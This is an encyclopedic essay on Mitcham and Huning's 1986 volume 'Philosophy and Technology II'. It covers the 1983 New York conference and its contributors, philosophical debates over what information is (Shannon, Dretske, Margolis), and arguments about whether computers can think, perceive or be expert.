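# Mitcham and Huning's "Philosophy and Technology II" (1986) on information technology and computers

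## The 1983 conference, the book and its contributors

*Philosophy and Technology II: Information Technology and Computers in Theory and Practice* is a collection of twenty philosophical papers on computing that Carl Mitcham and Alois Huning (1986) edited for the Dordrecht publisher Reidel. It belongs to the philosophy of technology, which studies what technology is, what kind of knowledge it involves and how it changes human life. "Information technology" here covers computers, microelectronics and telecommunications. The contributors discuss what information is, whether a computer can think or perceive, and how computers affect work, politics and morals.

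Mitcham and Huning selected the papers from an international conference held in New York from 3 to 7 September 1983. The Philosophy and Technology Studies Center of the Polytechnic Institute of New York organised the conference with the Society for Philosophy and Technology. Vieweg of Braunschweig published a German version first, in 1985, as *Technikphilosophie im Zeitalter der Informationstechnik* ("philosophy of technology in the age of information technology"). The English volume followed in 1986 as number 90 of the Boston Studies in the Philosophy of Science.

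The society was young and rather loosely organised. Mitcham (1994), in *Thinking Through Technology*, traces it to two conferences that Paul Durbin, a philosopher at the University of Delaware, organised in 1975 and 1977. Participants at the second considered electing officers but did not hold an election. Durbin asked for nominations again in 1979 and ran an election through his newsletter in 1980. Little else happened for more than a year, until Friedrich Rapp, who had written and edited books on the theory of technology in Germany, suggested a joint German-American conference to Durbin. It met at Bad Homburg in 1981. Durbin and Rapp edited its proceedings as *Philosophy and Technology* (1983), which is why the New York volume is numbered "II".

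Mitcham had already published an anthology of readings in the field (1972) and a bibliography of it (1973), both with Robert Mackey. Durbin (2006), in *Philosophy of Technology*, lists him among the society's first four presidents. Huning taught at the University of Düsseldorf and had written on technology and human rights for the Bad Homburg volume. Durbin groups him with the Germans whose main concern was professional ethics and treats him as representing the society's international contacts.

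### Three parts and two languages

Five of the papers deal with the metaphysical and epistemological character of information, six with interactions between people and computers, and nine with ethical and political issues. The chapters in each part are arranged alphabetically by author, so they do not build an argument from one to the next.

Lenk and Mitcham, who were also involved in the society's German and American sides, each wrote one of the nine ethical and political papers. In the seventeenth chapter, "Socio-Philosophical Notes on the Implications of Computer Revolution", Lenk (1986) argues against the view that computers must lead to technocracy, the rule of technical experts. Mitcham wrote the eighteenth, "Information Technology and the Problem of Incontinence". Incontinence is a term from ancient ethics for knowing the good and failing to do it. Mitcham later reworked the paper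 for the tenth chapter of *Thinking Through Technology*.

| Part | German-speaking authors | Authors working in the United States | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Sybille Krämer-Friedrich, Friedrich Rapp, Günter Ropohl, Werner Strombach | Paul Levinson | |
| Human beings and computers | Heinrich Beck | Fred Dretske, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, Patrick Heelan, Earl MacCormac, Joseph Margolis | |
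| Ethics and politics | Hans Lenk, Wolfgang Schirmacher, Walther Zimmerli | Albert Borgmann, Edmund Byrne, Carl Mitcham, Langdon Winner | Daniel Cérézuelle (French), Nathaniel Laor and Joseph Agassi (Israeli) |

Ten of the papers are by Americans, eight by German speakers and two by writers from elsewhere. (Borgmann was born in Germany but taught in Montana.) The American and German-speaking groups hardly overlap in subject until the third part. Germans wrote four of the five papers on information, and Americans wrote five of the six on whether machines have anything like a mind. Neither group shared a single philosophical approach. Among the Germans alone, Durbin distinguishes Ropohl, who worked from systems theory, Rapp, an analytic philosopher influenced by Mario Bunge, and Schirmacher, a follower of Martin Heidegger.

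In 1994 Mitcham classed more than two-thirds of the published papers as "ethical-political" and cited the figure as evidence that the society was drifting away from theory. The volume's own division gives a count of nine out of twenty. To reach two-thirds, he must have included at least five papers from the first two parts. Some of the titles there allow this, since Ropohl's mentions the "social dangers" of information technology and Beck's ends with "responsible freedom". But a paper on what information is is still theoretical even if its author also worries about society, so nine is probably the better guide to the book's contents.

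A select annotated bibliography fills pages 307 to 339, close to a tenth of the volume. It has separate sections for earlier bibliographies, historical studies and technical studies, followed by a general list and an author index. It was useful because the subject had no textbook or journal of its own.

### Computing in 1983

Apple had sold its Apple II since 1977 and IBM its Personal Computer since August 1981, and at the start of 1983 *Time* put the computer on its cover in place of a man or woman of the year. These microcomputers, small machines built around a single-chip processor, were the most visible part of what people then called the microelectronic revolution, the spread of cheap chips through work, the home and administration. Research in artificial intelligence mostly used larger machines and focused on symbolic AI, programs built from explicit symbols and hand-written rules.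 The field's main commercial hope was the expert system, which applies rules gathered from human specialists to a narrow task. MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program for diagnosing bacterial infections, held several hundred rules of the form "if the organism has such-and-such features, then there is evidence that it is this bacterium". It started from a possible conclusion, searched for rules that would support it, and asked the doctor for the facts those rules needed. An older program, DENDRAL, worked out the structure of the molecule in an unknown organic sample from spectroscopic data, as Paul Thagard describes in *The Blackwell Guide to the Philosophy of Computing and Information* (2004), edited by Luciano Floridi. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry had begun its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that would run many logical inferences in parallel and converse in ordinary language,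 and the Americans and Europeans, alarmed, were setting up programmes to match it.

Lenk's reference list gives some idea of what a German philosopher read on the subject. Seven of the twelve works are books that he wrote or edited himself. The others include David Burnham's *The Rise of the Computer State* (1983), a report to the Club of Rome on microelectronics and society (1982), and *The Second Self* (1984), Sherry Turkle's study of computers and the human spirit. Turkle's book came out after the conference, so Lenk must have kept revising his paper. The list includes no technical work on artificial intelligence, but he hardly needed any for a paper on consumption, self-achievement and technocracy.

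### Mitcham's two claims

In his introduction to the volume, Mitcham (1986) argues that philosophical interest in computers and information technology closely paralleled the scientific and technical developments. He also makes the bolder claim that reflection on computers has from its origins been one of the primary parts of the philosophy of technology, particularly among English-speaking philosophers. He supports both claims by reviewing historical moments and surveying the issues, and ends by placing the conference papers in that framework.

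The first claim, that philosophers responded promptly, is easy to accept. Claude Shannon published his mathematical theory of communication in 1948, and Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had outlined a philosophical theory of information by 1952. In the chronology that opens *Thinking Through Technology*, Mitcham dates public discussion of artificial intelligence from the first electronic computer, ENIAC, in 1946. He also notes that the 1968 World Congress of Philosophy in Vienna had a special colloquium on cybernetics (the study of self-regulating systems) and the philosophy of technology. The New York conference met two years after IBM released its first personal computer. These dates don't show whether philosophers kept up with the details.

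The society's previous volume, the Bad Homburg proceedings, counts against the second claim. Apart from Durbin's introduction, it contains twenty-two contributions, which cover the regulation of technology, technology assessment, responsibilities towards nature, the metaphysics and history of technology, and the prospects of the discipline. None has computers, information or artificial intelligence in its title. The closest match is a section headed "Cybernetic Art" in Schirmacher's paper on Heidegger. Ten of the twenty-two authors came from the English-speaking side, where Mitcham's claim should be strongest.

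Titles are a crude measure. Robert Cohen's paper for that volume, on the social implications of recent innovations, may well have discussed computers. The society's other publications also contain at least one exception. Durbin (1999), in his *Guest Editor's Introduction* to an issue of the society's journal, mentions an analysis of the concept of information that Kristin Shrader-Frechette published in an early volume of the annual *Research in Philosophy and Technology*. Still, one would expect more if computing had been a primary theme from the start. The American symposium of 1965, by Mitcham's account the first scholarly meeting to take the philosophy of technology as a theme in its own right, does not help either, since its papers dealt with how technology relates to science, skill and human nature.

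Mitcham's claim is right if the philosophy of technology is defined broadly enough to include the logicians, philosophers of mind and cyberneticians who had argued about computers since the 1940s, mostly without calling their work by that name. Among the people who met at Bad Homburg, what he describes had barely begun.

The list of contributors fits this second picture. Nine of the twenty-two authors in the New York volume had also written for the Bad Homburg one: Byrne, Lenk, Margolis, Mitcham, Rapp, Ropohl, Schirmacher, Winner and Zimmerli. Within two years all nine had turned to computing from subjects such as technology assessment, technological determinism and the religious origins of modern technology. But of the seven authors in the part on human beings and computers, only Margolis had written for the earlier volume. Dretske came from the theory of knowledge, and Hubert Dreyfus had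 been criticising artificial intelligence since the 1960s. The conference brought these two groups together, which seems a better description of its place in the history than the one Mitcham gave.

### After 1986

The society soon started its own book series, also called *Philosophy and Technology*, and numbered it from volume 3 because it treated the two Boston Studies volumes as forerunners. Volume 3, *Technology and Responsibility* (1987), is the proceedings of the next conference, at Enschede in the Netherlands, and contains an early response to the New York papers. In *Incontinence and biomedicine*, Guilmet and Whited (1987) took up Mitcham's question of whether one can know the good and not do it. They applied it to the responsible and irresponsible uses of Western medicine among the Puyallup Indians of Washington State since their first recorded contact with Western culture, and did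 not discuss computers. They thought Mitcham's model needed expanding to fit a meeting of two cultures.

The New York conference was the only one of the society's first seven devoted to computers. The other themes Mitcham lists for conferences up to 1993 are responsibility, development in the Third World, democracy, technologies of discovery, and the environment.

Later accounts of the society gave the volume little weight. Joseph Pitt, a philosopher of science who attended in 1983, complained afterwards that at the society's meetings he heard only careful criticism of risk assessment, which he associated with Shrader-Frechette, and social criticism, which he disliked. Dretske's paper on meaning and the Dreyfus brothers' paper on expertise fit neither description, so either Pitt's memory was selective or he was complaining about the meetings in general. Durbin, who quotes him, replied with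 a list of rigorous papers from the society's publications. For the second volume of *Philosophy and Technology* he names Ted Lockhart on engineering practice and Shrader-Frechette on risk analysis, but neither has a paper in Mitcham and Huning's book.

In his longer 2006 history, Durbin goes thinker by thinker, looking for the disagreements that define each one. Six of the New York contributors have chapters named after them: Mitcham, Margolis, Agassi, Byrne, Winner and Borgmann. Computing shares chapter 20 of 25 with engineering ethics, under the name of Deborah Johnson, who was not in the volume. Arranging the history by thinker suits a field with many disagreements, but it makes a conference on a single subject easy to overlook.

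The volume fared better among philosophers of computing. In the preface to the Blackwell guide, Floridi directs readers to five works for references on how the information revolution had changed philosophy. Mitcham and Huning's is the only one published before 1998.

Mitcham wrote the guide's chapter on the "Philosophy of Information Technology", which covers a much longer history than he had in 1986. He now counts speech and writing as the first information technologies. He begins with biblical and Greek sources, including Plato's tale of King Thamus, who rejects the invention of writing because it would replace real memory with a substitute, and continues through medieval interpretation of scripture and the printing press to the computer. He then divides recent philosophy into "expansionist" and "limitationist" approaches. Expansionists start from the technical idea of information and extend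 it to nature, life and thought. Limitationists ask what information technology threatens or conceals, and their concerns range from privacy and accountability to metaphysics, as in Heidegger. Mitcham compares the contrast to that between Hegel and Socrates. Two of his New York contributors appear on opposite sides. Schirmacher, in a 1994 work, is an expansionist who sees information technology as an artificial nature in which people are free to live playfully. Zimmerli's 1986 paper supports the limitationist side by arguing that when many technicians write a program that nobody can fully test, it becomes hard to say who is responsible for what it does.

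## What the contributors said information is

The philosophers whom Mitcham called expansionists start from the technical idea of information, which comes from Claude Shannon. Shannon was a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, and in 1948 he wanted to know how much traffic a telephone or telegraph line could carry. He treated the sender as a source that picks one message from a list of possible messages, and he measured its output by how hard the pick is to predict. If each message has a probability p, the average information per message is

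H = −Σ p log₂ p

Information is measured in bits. A single message of probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a rare message carries more than a common one. A fair coin toss yields 1 bit, a die throw about 2.6 bits, and the position of a marker placed on a random square of a chessboard 6 bits.

Suppose a weather station sends one word each morning. It sends "dry" on half of all mornings, "rain" on a quarter, and "snow" and "fog" on an eighth each. Its messages average (½ × 1) + (¼ × 2) + (⅛ × 3) + (⅛ × 3) = 1.75 bits per word. On Monday it sends "snow", and snow is falling. On Tuesday a clerk misreads the instruments and sends "fog" under a clear sky. Each report has a probability of one eighth, so each carries 3 bits, whether or not it is true.

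Shannon had a second quantity, for how far the messages depend on conditions at the source. Calculated over a year, it would show that the clerk is unreliable, but it does not measure truth either. If there were only two possible messages, a station that always sent the wrong one would score as well as one that always sent the right one, since a listener who knew the messages were always wrong could work out the weather perfectly. Van den Herik (2013) points out another odd result in *Is Information Out There?*, which is that a page of random letters contains more information than a page of English.

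Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his measure of information, because an engineer has to transmit any message a customer might send. But few people would ordinarily say that a station's false weather report gave information to someone who believed it. So philosophers had reason to ask whether Shannon had measured information at all.

### The German papers

The first paper on information in Mitcham and Huning's volume is Sybille Krämer-Friedrich's "Information Measurement and Information Technology: A Myth of the Twentieth Century". The media theorist Friedrich Kittler later used the word "myth" to opposite effect in *Myth of information* (1995). He argued that Shannon's definition is exact because Shannon expressly excluded semantics, and that information is therefore the opposite of myth, which had been the great resource of all semantics. The only trace of myth he saw in the theory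 was the Pentagon's, since a secret cryptographic version had existed beside the official one. The two views need not conflict, because a formula can be exact while people believe a myth about it, for example that a society which transmits more bits knows more.

Philosophers of science call an observation theory-laden when nobody could make it without already accepting some theory, as when a radiologist sees a fracture where other people see grey smudges. In *The Theory-Ladenness of Information*, Friedrich Rapp (1986) objects that information theory itself tacitly presupposes a conceptual background, and he tries to set out that background's logical structure, particularly for computers and information technologies.

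The weather station has such a background, because somebody decided that "fog" and "dry" are separate messages. If the station reported foggy mornings as dry, the same weather would yield an average of about 1.3 bits instead of 1.75. A figure in bits is therefore incomplete without the list of possibilities it is based on. Once that list is fixed, the figure is not subjective, just as the number of things in a room is settled once one has decided whether to count chairs or chair legs.

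Rafael Capurro, a philosopher of information science, drew a bolder conclusion from similar premises. In October 1986 he spoke at the same New York centre about a question that the series editors, Robert Cohen and Marx Wartofsky, had asked in the preface to the conference volume, namely what information is. In *Hermeneutics and the Phenomenon of Information* (2000), the enlarged version of his talk, Capurro answers that it is "the shape of knowledge at the end of modernity". He means that it comes in fragments, that a community shares it, and that it does not exist apart from its media or from those who know it. His example is a bibliographic database, whose makers choose a field, a classification scheme and a list of index terms before anyone searches it. Searchers also bring their own backgrounds, so every search is an act of interpretation. This describes the use of a library catalogue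 well, but it doesn't show that the catalogue holds no information until someone consults it.

Günter Ropohl titled his paper "Information Does Not Make Sense", with an alternative title about a "relevance gap" in information technology and its dangers for society. The Swedish systems theorist Börje Langefors drew a similar line between signs and sense in the same year. In *Information and Management Systems*, Langefors (1986) holds that data are just signs and that information is knowledge. Designers must therefore fit the data to the users' frame of reference, because the same data cannot be intelligible to everybody. A file that a payroll clerk reads easily may mean nothing to the company doctor. Ropohl's title, however, uses "information" for what lacks sense, which Langefors would call data. Part of the dispute over information is about whether the word should refer to signs or to knowledge.

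In *"Information" in Epistemological and Ontological Perspective*, Werner Strombach (1986) asks what kind of thing information is. He reviews the definitions of the East German philosopher Georg Klaus, of Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, and of the logician Gotthard Günther. He argues that, as a human phenomenon, information involves communication, and that logically it is a kind of relation. He gives it the same status as Karl Popper's "World 3", which contains the products of thought, such as theories and problems. Popper distinguished these from physical things and mental states. People make the products of thought but do not control all their properties. For instance, they invented the counting numbers and then had to discover which ones are prime. Popper thought that a table of logarithms printed by a computer and never read would still contain knowledge.

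Strombach also accepts the physicist and philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker's suggestion that information is connected with Aristotle's notion of form, the structure that makes a lump of bronze a statue. This fits badly with World 3, which was empty until people began to think and talk, because an oak has an Aristotelian form whether or not people exist. Perhaps Strombach called information a relation to keep both ideas, since a form could then become information when it stands in the right relation to someone who communicates. On that reading, he just barely belongs with those who make information depend on people.

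### Information without interpreters

Fred Dretske had argued in detail for the opposite view in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), two years before he spoke in New York on whether machines can mean anything. He wanted to explain how minds arise in a world that did not always contain them, so he could not treat information as dependent on minds. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), Dretske agrees with the critics that Shannon's averages are not information in the ordinary sense. He observes that one can average the amount of information in two messages but not their content, such as the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. He keeps Shannon's idea that a signal must depend on its source and adds an account of what the signal is about.

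Let r be a signal, s the thing it concerns, F a property, and k whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. Then r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

Dretske holds that a working petrol gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank because, given its reading, the probability of petrol is 1. The connection between the reading and what it indicates has to be lawful. If two rooms are both at 72°F, the thermometer in the first carries information about that room only, because it would not read 72 unless that room were at 72, whatever the temperature of the second. It carries this information even if no one looks at it. Dretske concludes that information was in the world before people were, and that minds grew out of it.

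Dretske has reasons for requiring a probability of 1. With a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry two pieces of information, each with a probability of 0.91, without carrying both together, because their joint probability may be only about 0.83. A lower threshold would also conflict with what he calls the xerox principle, which holds that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. Two links at 0.91 can break this chain. He also connects information with knowledge. If someone draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, nobody knows that it is red, so nobody has the information that it is red.

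Under this definition, Tuesday's weather report did not carry the information that there was fog, because there was none. For Dretske, false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. Monday's report is a harder case for him. It was true, and people could see that it was, but the clerk sometimes makes mistakes. The probability of snow given the word "snow" is therefore below 1, so the report did not carry the information that it was snowing. Dretske knew the worry that hardly any signal passes his test. He replies that a signal has to exclude only some possibilities of error, which he calls "relevant alternatives". A gauge, for example, need not exclude every conceivable fault in the wiring, but the mistakes of a clerk who errs every few weeks are presumably relevant.

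Paul Levinson, the only American in this part of the volume, also traces information back beyond human communication. His *Information Technologies as Vehicles of Evolution* (1986) treats all evolution as the progressive development of embodied knowledge, which takes a new form once technology serves the pursuit of knowledge. He distinguishes four kinds of such technology. Microscopes and telescopes extend perception, and computers enhance the processing of thought. Written languages spread information at a high level of abstraction, and photographs and television spread it at a high level of realism. The first page of his later book, *The Soft Edge* (1997), goes further and describes DNA and the living structures around it as information technology "par excellence" (quoted in Kelly, 1999, *What's So Natural About Technology?*).

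If Levinson is right about DNA, information is billions of years older than anyone who could interpret it. His four kinds of technology do not support this, since all of them serve human users, and a photograph is realistic only to someone who can see it. The word "progressive" is also doubtful, since some cave fish have lost their eyes through evolution. If that loss counts as embodied knowledge that caves are dark, then any change that survives counts as knowledge, and the thesis excludes very little.

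### Margolis's case for the interpreter

Margolis (1986), in *Information, Artificial Intelligence, and the Praxical*, describes the disagreement in general terms as one between "top-down" views, on which the concept of information depends on the conditions under which human beings interpret things, and "bottom-up" views, which deny this. He divides bottom-up views into physicalistic ones, which stay with the physical facts, a "Leibnizian" one, which is Dretske's, and a "homuncular" one, which is Daniel Dennett's. Dennett explains an intelligent system by breaking it down into less intelligent subsystems, or homunculi, and breaks those down in turn until the jobs are so simple that a switch could do them. The label for Dretske is apt if Margolis had in mind Leibniz's doctrine of expression, on which one thing expresses another when a constant, regular relation holds between them. It is also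 fair to treat the two men as allies, since Adams, in *The Informational Turn in Philosophy*, places both in a project that began with Wiener and Alan Turing, of making a mind out of informational and computational materials.

Margolis finds the top-down view more reasonable and promising because it favours a technological or "praxical" conception of information and artificial intelligence, one that starts from human practice. This is a good argument for computers, since the same pattern of voltages in a memory chip can stand for a letter, a number or a patch of colour, and only the program and the people who use it determine which. The argument is much weaker for tree rings, which nobody designed to record anything. A tree that fell before there were people still had a ring for each year. Margolis's reason seems to work only if artefacts are the standard case of information, which Dretske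 denies.

Dretske argues that anyone who says information depends on an interpreter assumes what philosophers need to explain. People can interpret things and television sets cannot, and a concept of information that already includes interpreters cannot explain this difference. Margolis could accept the charge and deny that it undermines his view. He had argued in *Persons and Minds* (1978) that persons are products of culture and that no account of their physical parts can capture them, so he did not expect such an account to explain interpretation. This reply is consistent, but it does not explain how interpretation began.

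Van den Herik offers further arguments for the top-down view. Nobody could read Egyptian hieroglyphs before the discovery of the Rosetta Stone, and nobody can yet read the Voynich manuscript, a fifteenth-century book in an unknown script. Van den Herik infers that such marks have meaning only in relation to someone who can interpret them. This doesn't count against Dretske's view, because Dretske separates meaning from information. When Herman says he won't come to a party, his statement means only that he won't come, but it may also carry the information that he dislikes the host or that he speaks English. Likewise, even when nobody could read the hieroglyphs, they carried the information that someone had worked the stone.

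Van den Herik also argues that informational content without an interpreter would never cause anything, so talk of it is superfluous. Such content would be like the meaning of the words in Dretske's own example of a soprano who breaks a glass with a high note. The pitch breaks the glass, and the meaning plays no part. Dretske can answer from his account of belief, on which a structure in the brain acquires, during learning, the job of carrying a certain kind of information. The voltages then cause what happens, but the information explains why the structure has that job rather than another.

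The relevant alternatives are a more serious difficulty. Someone must decide which errors a gauge or a clerk has to exclude before their signals count, and the natural standard is what is at stake. A motorist, for example, ignores faults that an aircraft mechanic would check. If human purposes decide which alternatives are relevant, the definition again depends on an interpreter. Dretske makes a similar allowance for the receiver's knowledge, k, and says that it leaves information objective. In chess, learning that a knight is not on one square tells a player where it is only if he already knows that all but one of its other possible squares are full. Dretske can trace that knowledge back to earlier signals, but he can't account for purposes so simply. Snow reports depend lawfully on snow whoever is listening. Whether that dependence is good enough for a report to count as information that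 snow is falling appears to be partly up to the listeners, and Margolis has the stronger argument on this narrower point.

### Later attempts to settle the question

John Mingers and Craig Standing, who work in information systems, report in *What is information?* (2018) that their discipline has no definition of information. One of its most rigorous attempts to define fundamental concepts covers 28 of them but leaves information out. Their own theory is close to Dretske's. They define information as the true content of a sign, meaning what must be the case for the sign to exist as and when it does. Signs carry information even if nobody ever observes them. They call a message's effect on a particular receiver its "import", which is subjective. A false sign still carries information about its real causes, so Tuesday's report would carry the information that the clerk had made a mistake. Randomness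 can also be informative. Analysts in the Second World War found that German V1 flying bombs were landing at random, and inferred that the bombs had no guidance system.

Distinguishing information from import makes room for the critics' concerns about relevance and sense while keeping information objective. This is less likely to satisfy van den Herik, who would ask how a bomb crater can have the kind of content a sentence has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* points to a related distinction between information and access to it. A person must know that smoke and fire go together to get from smoke the information that there is fire, but Dretske can grant this without making the information itself depend on anybody.

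Other writers doubt that one concept can cover all these uses. *Is a Unified Theory of Information Feasible?* describes a trilemma for anyone who uses the word across several sciences. Information might be the same thing everywhere, but processes in cells and in computers differ a great deal. The word might apply by analogy, but then one use must be the original, and if that is the human one, atoms "in some way" talk to each other. Or physicists and teachers might mean different things by it, in which case the concept doesn't unify their fields.

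In *Why can information not be defined as being purely epistemic?*, Krzanowski separates epistemic information, which concerns meaning and knowledge, from ontological information, the structures and forms of objects, and argues that the first does not account for the second. Strombach had tried to include both in 1986. Krzanowski's later review of the field (2025) still covers several concepts of information, including physical information and information in nature. So nearly forty years after the New York papers appeared, the question Cohen and Wartofsky asked in their preface had no agreed answer.

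## Whether computers can think, perceive or be expert

In *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, Dretske (1986) argues that computers do not think and do not even do arithmetic. This may seem surprising, because on his 1981 theory a petrol gauge can carry information even if nobody reads it. His 1986 argument has three steps, which a pocket calculator can illustrate.

Dretske first distinguishes what people do with instruments from what the instruments do. When a woman presses 7, +, 5 and = on a calculator and it displays 12, she has added 7 and 5 with the calculator, much as she might knock in a nail with a hammer. It doesn't follow that the calculator has added anything. The distinction proves little by itself, because a manager can also get a column of figures added by giving it to an accountant, and the accountant still adds.

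Dretske therefore denies that the calculator adds. It only manipulates electrical impulses to which people have assigned numbers, and they could have assigned different ones. If each numeral n on the keys and display stands for 2 to the power n, entering 7 + 5 multiplies 128 by 32 and gives 4,096. (A slide rule likewise multiplies numbers by adding lengths.) Nothing in the circuit determines whether the calculator is adding or multiplying.

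In the last step of his argument, Dretske holds that symbols are information only if they have some relevance for whatever manipulates them, which is a stricter condition than in his 1981 theory. The 12 is relevant to the woman, who may be counting chairs for a dinner, but not to the calculator. Perhaps the two views are consistent because a gauge's reading depends on the petrol by natural law, while a numeral's meaning depends on convention.

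### What would make a symbol matter

Dretske said more about this in "Machines and the Mental", his 1985 address to the American Philosophical Association. In *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, Hauser and Rapaport (2005) discuss one condition from the address, that correlations between symbols and the world must give at least some of the symbols a meaning of their own. In *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, Beckermann (1989) examined a further condition, that this meaning must help to explain what the system does.

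Dretske describes a police dog that has learned to wag its tail when it smells marijuana. Some state of the dog's brain means that marijuana is near, and that state moves the tail. Dretske denies that the dog believes there is marijuana, because what the state means does not explain the wag. When he smells marijuana himself and wags a finger, he says, what his brain state means does explain the movement. He uses a doorbell to show how a meaning could have effects. People have found that the bell rings when someone is at the door. That correlation gives the ring its meaning, and exposure to it has changed their brains so that the ring now sends them to the door. A calculator has no such history, because its makers wired it to show 12 and no correlation between numerals and things ever altered its circuits.

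Beckermann replies with the example of a dog called Hasso, whose owner rings a bell whenever there is food in the kitchen. Hasso learns to run there, so by Dretske's account he responds to the bell's meaning as much as any person does. Then the owner starts ringing the bell only when it rains. The bell's meaning has changed, but Hasso still runs to the kitchen. Beckermann concludes that people and animals are moved by the meaning they have come to associate with a sign, never by the sign's actual meaning.

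Dretske could accept this and add that the old correlation explains why Hasso has the association. The comparison between Hasso and people is harder for Dretske to answer. Dretske's police dog learned its job too, so if learning from a correlation is enough, both the dog and a machine that learns would qualify.

Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of, object more directly. Hauser argued in 1991, in a debate with Rapaport, that if a calculator, a laptop and a person all follow the same addition procedure, they all add in the same sense. He also thinks numbers are a bad case for Dretske, since nobody perceives numbers and numbers don't cause anything. At most, one could require an ability to count. A person cut off from all outside sensation could still count breaths, and Hauser suggests a calculator could count key presses. Rapaport points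 out that an ordinary calculator can't count them. He agrees that it thinks in the minimal sense of having one mental ability, but denies that it thinks in a fuller sense, because it cannot set its own problems or interpret its own answers.

The example with powers of two counts against Hauser. Two people could follow the same procedure on paper, one adding and the other multiplying, so the procedure alone doesn't determine what they are doing. The woman is adding because she can go on to set out twelve chairs. But a packing machine that counts seven bottles, then five, and closes the crate at twelve also connects its numerals to things in the world. Dretske's argument is good against pocket calculators but weaker against computers with sensors.

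### Five stages of skill

The calculator shows 12 whether or not it means anything by it, so no test of its answers could settle Dretske's question. In *From Socrates to Expert Systems* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who had worked on computers at the RAND Corporation, make a claim that tests could settle. They argue that expert systems are limited because their builders misunderstand expertise, which people reach as the last of five stages. In a revision of about 1997, they illustrate the stages with driving and chess.

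A novice driver learns rules based on features that anyone can recognise, such as the rule to change into second gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner also changes gear by the sound of the engine, having learned from examples how it sounds when racing or straining, which words can't adequately convey. Soon the driver notices more than anybody could attend to. Competent drivers cope by choosing a plan, which determines what they can ignore. If they leave a motorway too fast, they have to decide whether to ease off the accelerator, lift their foot altogether or brake. Because they made the choice themselves, they are relieved if it works and shaken if the car begins to skid.

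The last two stages depend on this emotional involvement. After a near-collision, one driver may adopt a stricter rule about overtaking, and the Dreyfuses expect that driver to stay merely competent. Another feels the fright without analysing it, and over many such experiences successful responses grow stronger and bad ones weaker. A proficient driver on a wet bend feels at once that the car is going too fast but still has to decide what to do, while an expert slows down without having to work it out.

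A novice chess player adds up the values of the pieces, while a grandmaster can find a good move in five or ten seconds. Stuart Dreyfus asked the international master Julio Kaplan to add up spoken numbers, given at about one per second, while playing at five seconds a move. Kaplan still outplayed a slightly weaker master. The Dreyfuses take this as evidence that he relied on recognising positions, and they cite an estimate that a master can distinguish roughly 50,000 types of position.

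### Rules that experts no longer notice

Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who developed DENDRAL, explained such fluency differently. People learning to tie their shoes think hard about each step, but later they don't have to, because they have "compiled" the knowledge, a term he borrowed from computing. In his view, experts likewise still follow rules of thumb without noticing them, and a builder of expert systems has to draw the rules out by questioning the experts. Kaplan's games can't refute this, since unconscious rules would also leave his attention free for sums.

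The Dreyfuses think Feigenbaum's questioning of experts counts against him. They compare it with Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks a prophet for the rule by which he recognises piety and gets only examples. When Feigenbaum proposed a rule to an expert, the expert would agree, but add that anyone who had seen enough patients or rocks would know it wasn't true. Feigenbaum complained that knowledge threatened to become "ten thousand special cases". The Dreyfuses reply that expert knowledge does consist of special cases, and that experts who have to state rules fall back on the ones they learned at school and no longer use. They think a program built from those rules can beat a human beginner, because it is fast and has a huge memory, but will be competent at best.

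They grant that DENDRAL and MYCIN perform impressively in their narrow fields, which need little everyday common sense. They describe MYCIN loosely as a program that diagnoses blood diseases from cell counts and blood sugar, but it dealt with bacterial infections. They also overlook a blinded test, published in 1979, in which eight specialists judged prescriptions for ten cases of meningitis. The judges rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65 per cent of the time, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five Stanford specialists. The Stanford specialists worked from written summaries, which may have left out what an experienced doctor would notice at the bedside. Even so, a program that scores above five specialists on the same information is more than competent at that task.

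The Dreyfuses give more detail about Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which he began at IBM in 1947 with rules from master players. Feigenbaum wrote that it played championship checkers by 1961. Samuel said that it had once beaten a state champion, who then beat it in six games by mail. The correction of Feigenbaum is fair, but it shows little about what programs can do. In 1994, before the Dreyfuses revised their paper, a program called Chinook became the man-machine world champion at checkers after the human champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew because of illness.

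Hubert Dreyfus had another argument against rules, which Brey (2001) explains in *Hubert Dreyfus* with the word "hot". It can mean "at a high temperature" or "spicy", so a program needs a rule for choosing between the two, perhaps "if the text mentions a peppery dish, choose 'spicy'". But this rule fails if someone complains that a Mexican dish is too hot to touch. The program then needs another rule for when to apply the first, and so on without end.

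This argument doesn't quite work as logic, because a computer carries out its lowest-level instructions without having to interpret them, but it was a good prediction of how many exceptions programmers would have to write down. Douglas Lenat's CYC project set out in 1984 to record common sense in over a million statements, such as that unsupported objects fall. Brey reports that by 2001 nobody still expected it to solve machine translation.

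### Perception, metaphor and freedom

Seeing is another skill that people have without being able to state its rules. Heelan (1986), in *Machine Perception*, identifies three principles behind the computational theory of perception and calls them all fallacious. The first is a form of scientific realism, which holds that people see things correctly only if they see them with the structure of physical objects in Euclidean space, the space of school geometry. By this principle, someone who sees railway lines converge sees them wrongly. Heelan had already argued in his book *Space-Perception and the Philosophy of Science* (1983) that people often see space as non-Euclidean, and that they learned to see it as Euclidean from surroundings full of straight edges. If so, Euclidean vision is only one way of seeing and can't be the standard for the others.

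According to the second principle, seeing a thing is having a brain state computed from the retinal image alone. The radiologist reading an X-ray is a counterexample, since a patient looking at it has much the same retinal image but misses the fracture. A defender could avoid this objection by dropping "alone" and letting the computation also use stored knowledge.

The third, the "machine principle", equates understanding vision with knowing how to build a seeing machine. Later engineering supports Heelan here. Programs now recognise faces and objects, but Schuering and Schmid, in *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024), observe that it is often hard to say why such systems reach a particular decision. The builders of these systems know how to make them but cannot fully explain how they work.

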